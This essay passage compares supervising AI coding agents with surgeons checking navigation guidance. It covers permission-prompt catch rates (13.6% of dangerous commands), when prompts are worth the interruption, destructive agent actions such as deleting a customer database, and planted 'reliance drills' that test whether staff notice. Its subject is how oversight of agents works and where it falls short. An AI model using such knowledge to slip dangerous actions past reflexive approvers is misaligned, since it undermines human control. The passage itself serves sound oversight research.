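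These duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, so many ordinary coding agents may fall outside them. They also haven't taken effect. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that stand-alone high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and other high-risk systems have until August 2028.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A surgeon who doubts the screen can touch a bone, whose true position is fixed, and measure the error in millimetres. Someone supervising an AI agent may have no such reference. In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed disagreed about which price to use. In another task, the agent had to collect all the tuna starters on a recipe website, and one user accepted five of the six as "probably good enough".

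Checking a few well-placed landmarks also tests the guidance for the whole area around them, whereas checking one file written by an agent reveals little about the next. Agents can fail in more ways than navigation systems, too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of agents' possible sequences of actions and failures in advance. There is also far more to check. Anthropic writes that permission prompts leave developers with dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day.

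On the other hand, supervisors can often undo an agent's mistakes. Cho et al. point out that removing bone is irreversible, but a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. When an action is easy to undo, a mistake does little harm, so it often makes sense to let the agent proceed and have the supervisor review the work later.

A prompt that catches 13.6% of dangerous commands is worth the interruption only when the expected harm, *p* × *L*, is more than about seven times *c*. If it catches 5%, the expected harm has to be more than 20 times *c*. Saving prompts for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a customer database or publishing private code, would make each prompt more worthwhile and might also keep people from approving them by reflex.

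Supervisors of AI agents are also easier to test under realistic conditions than surgeons are. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. The surgical experiments are similarly artificial, because a hospital can't misalign the guidance on a real patient to see whether the surgeon notices. But a company can show its staff a dangerous command without running it, as Anthropic did with its testers.

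The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such "reliance drills" among proposed ways to monitor over-reliance on AI. If staff catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, a drill with 100 planted prompts would usually measure that rate to within about seven percentage points. The company would have to keep the drills rare, because people who expect planted prompts will check more carefully than usual.
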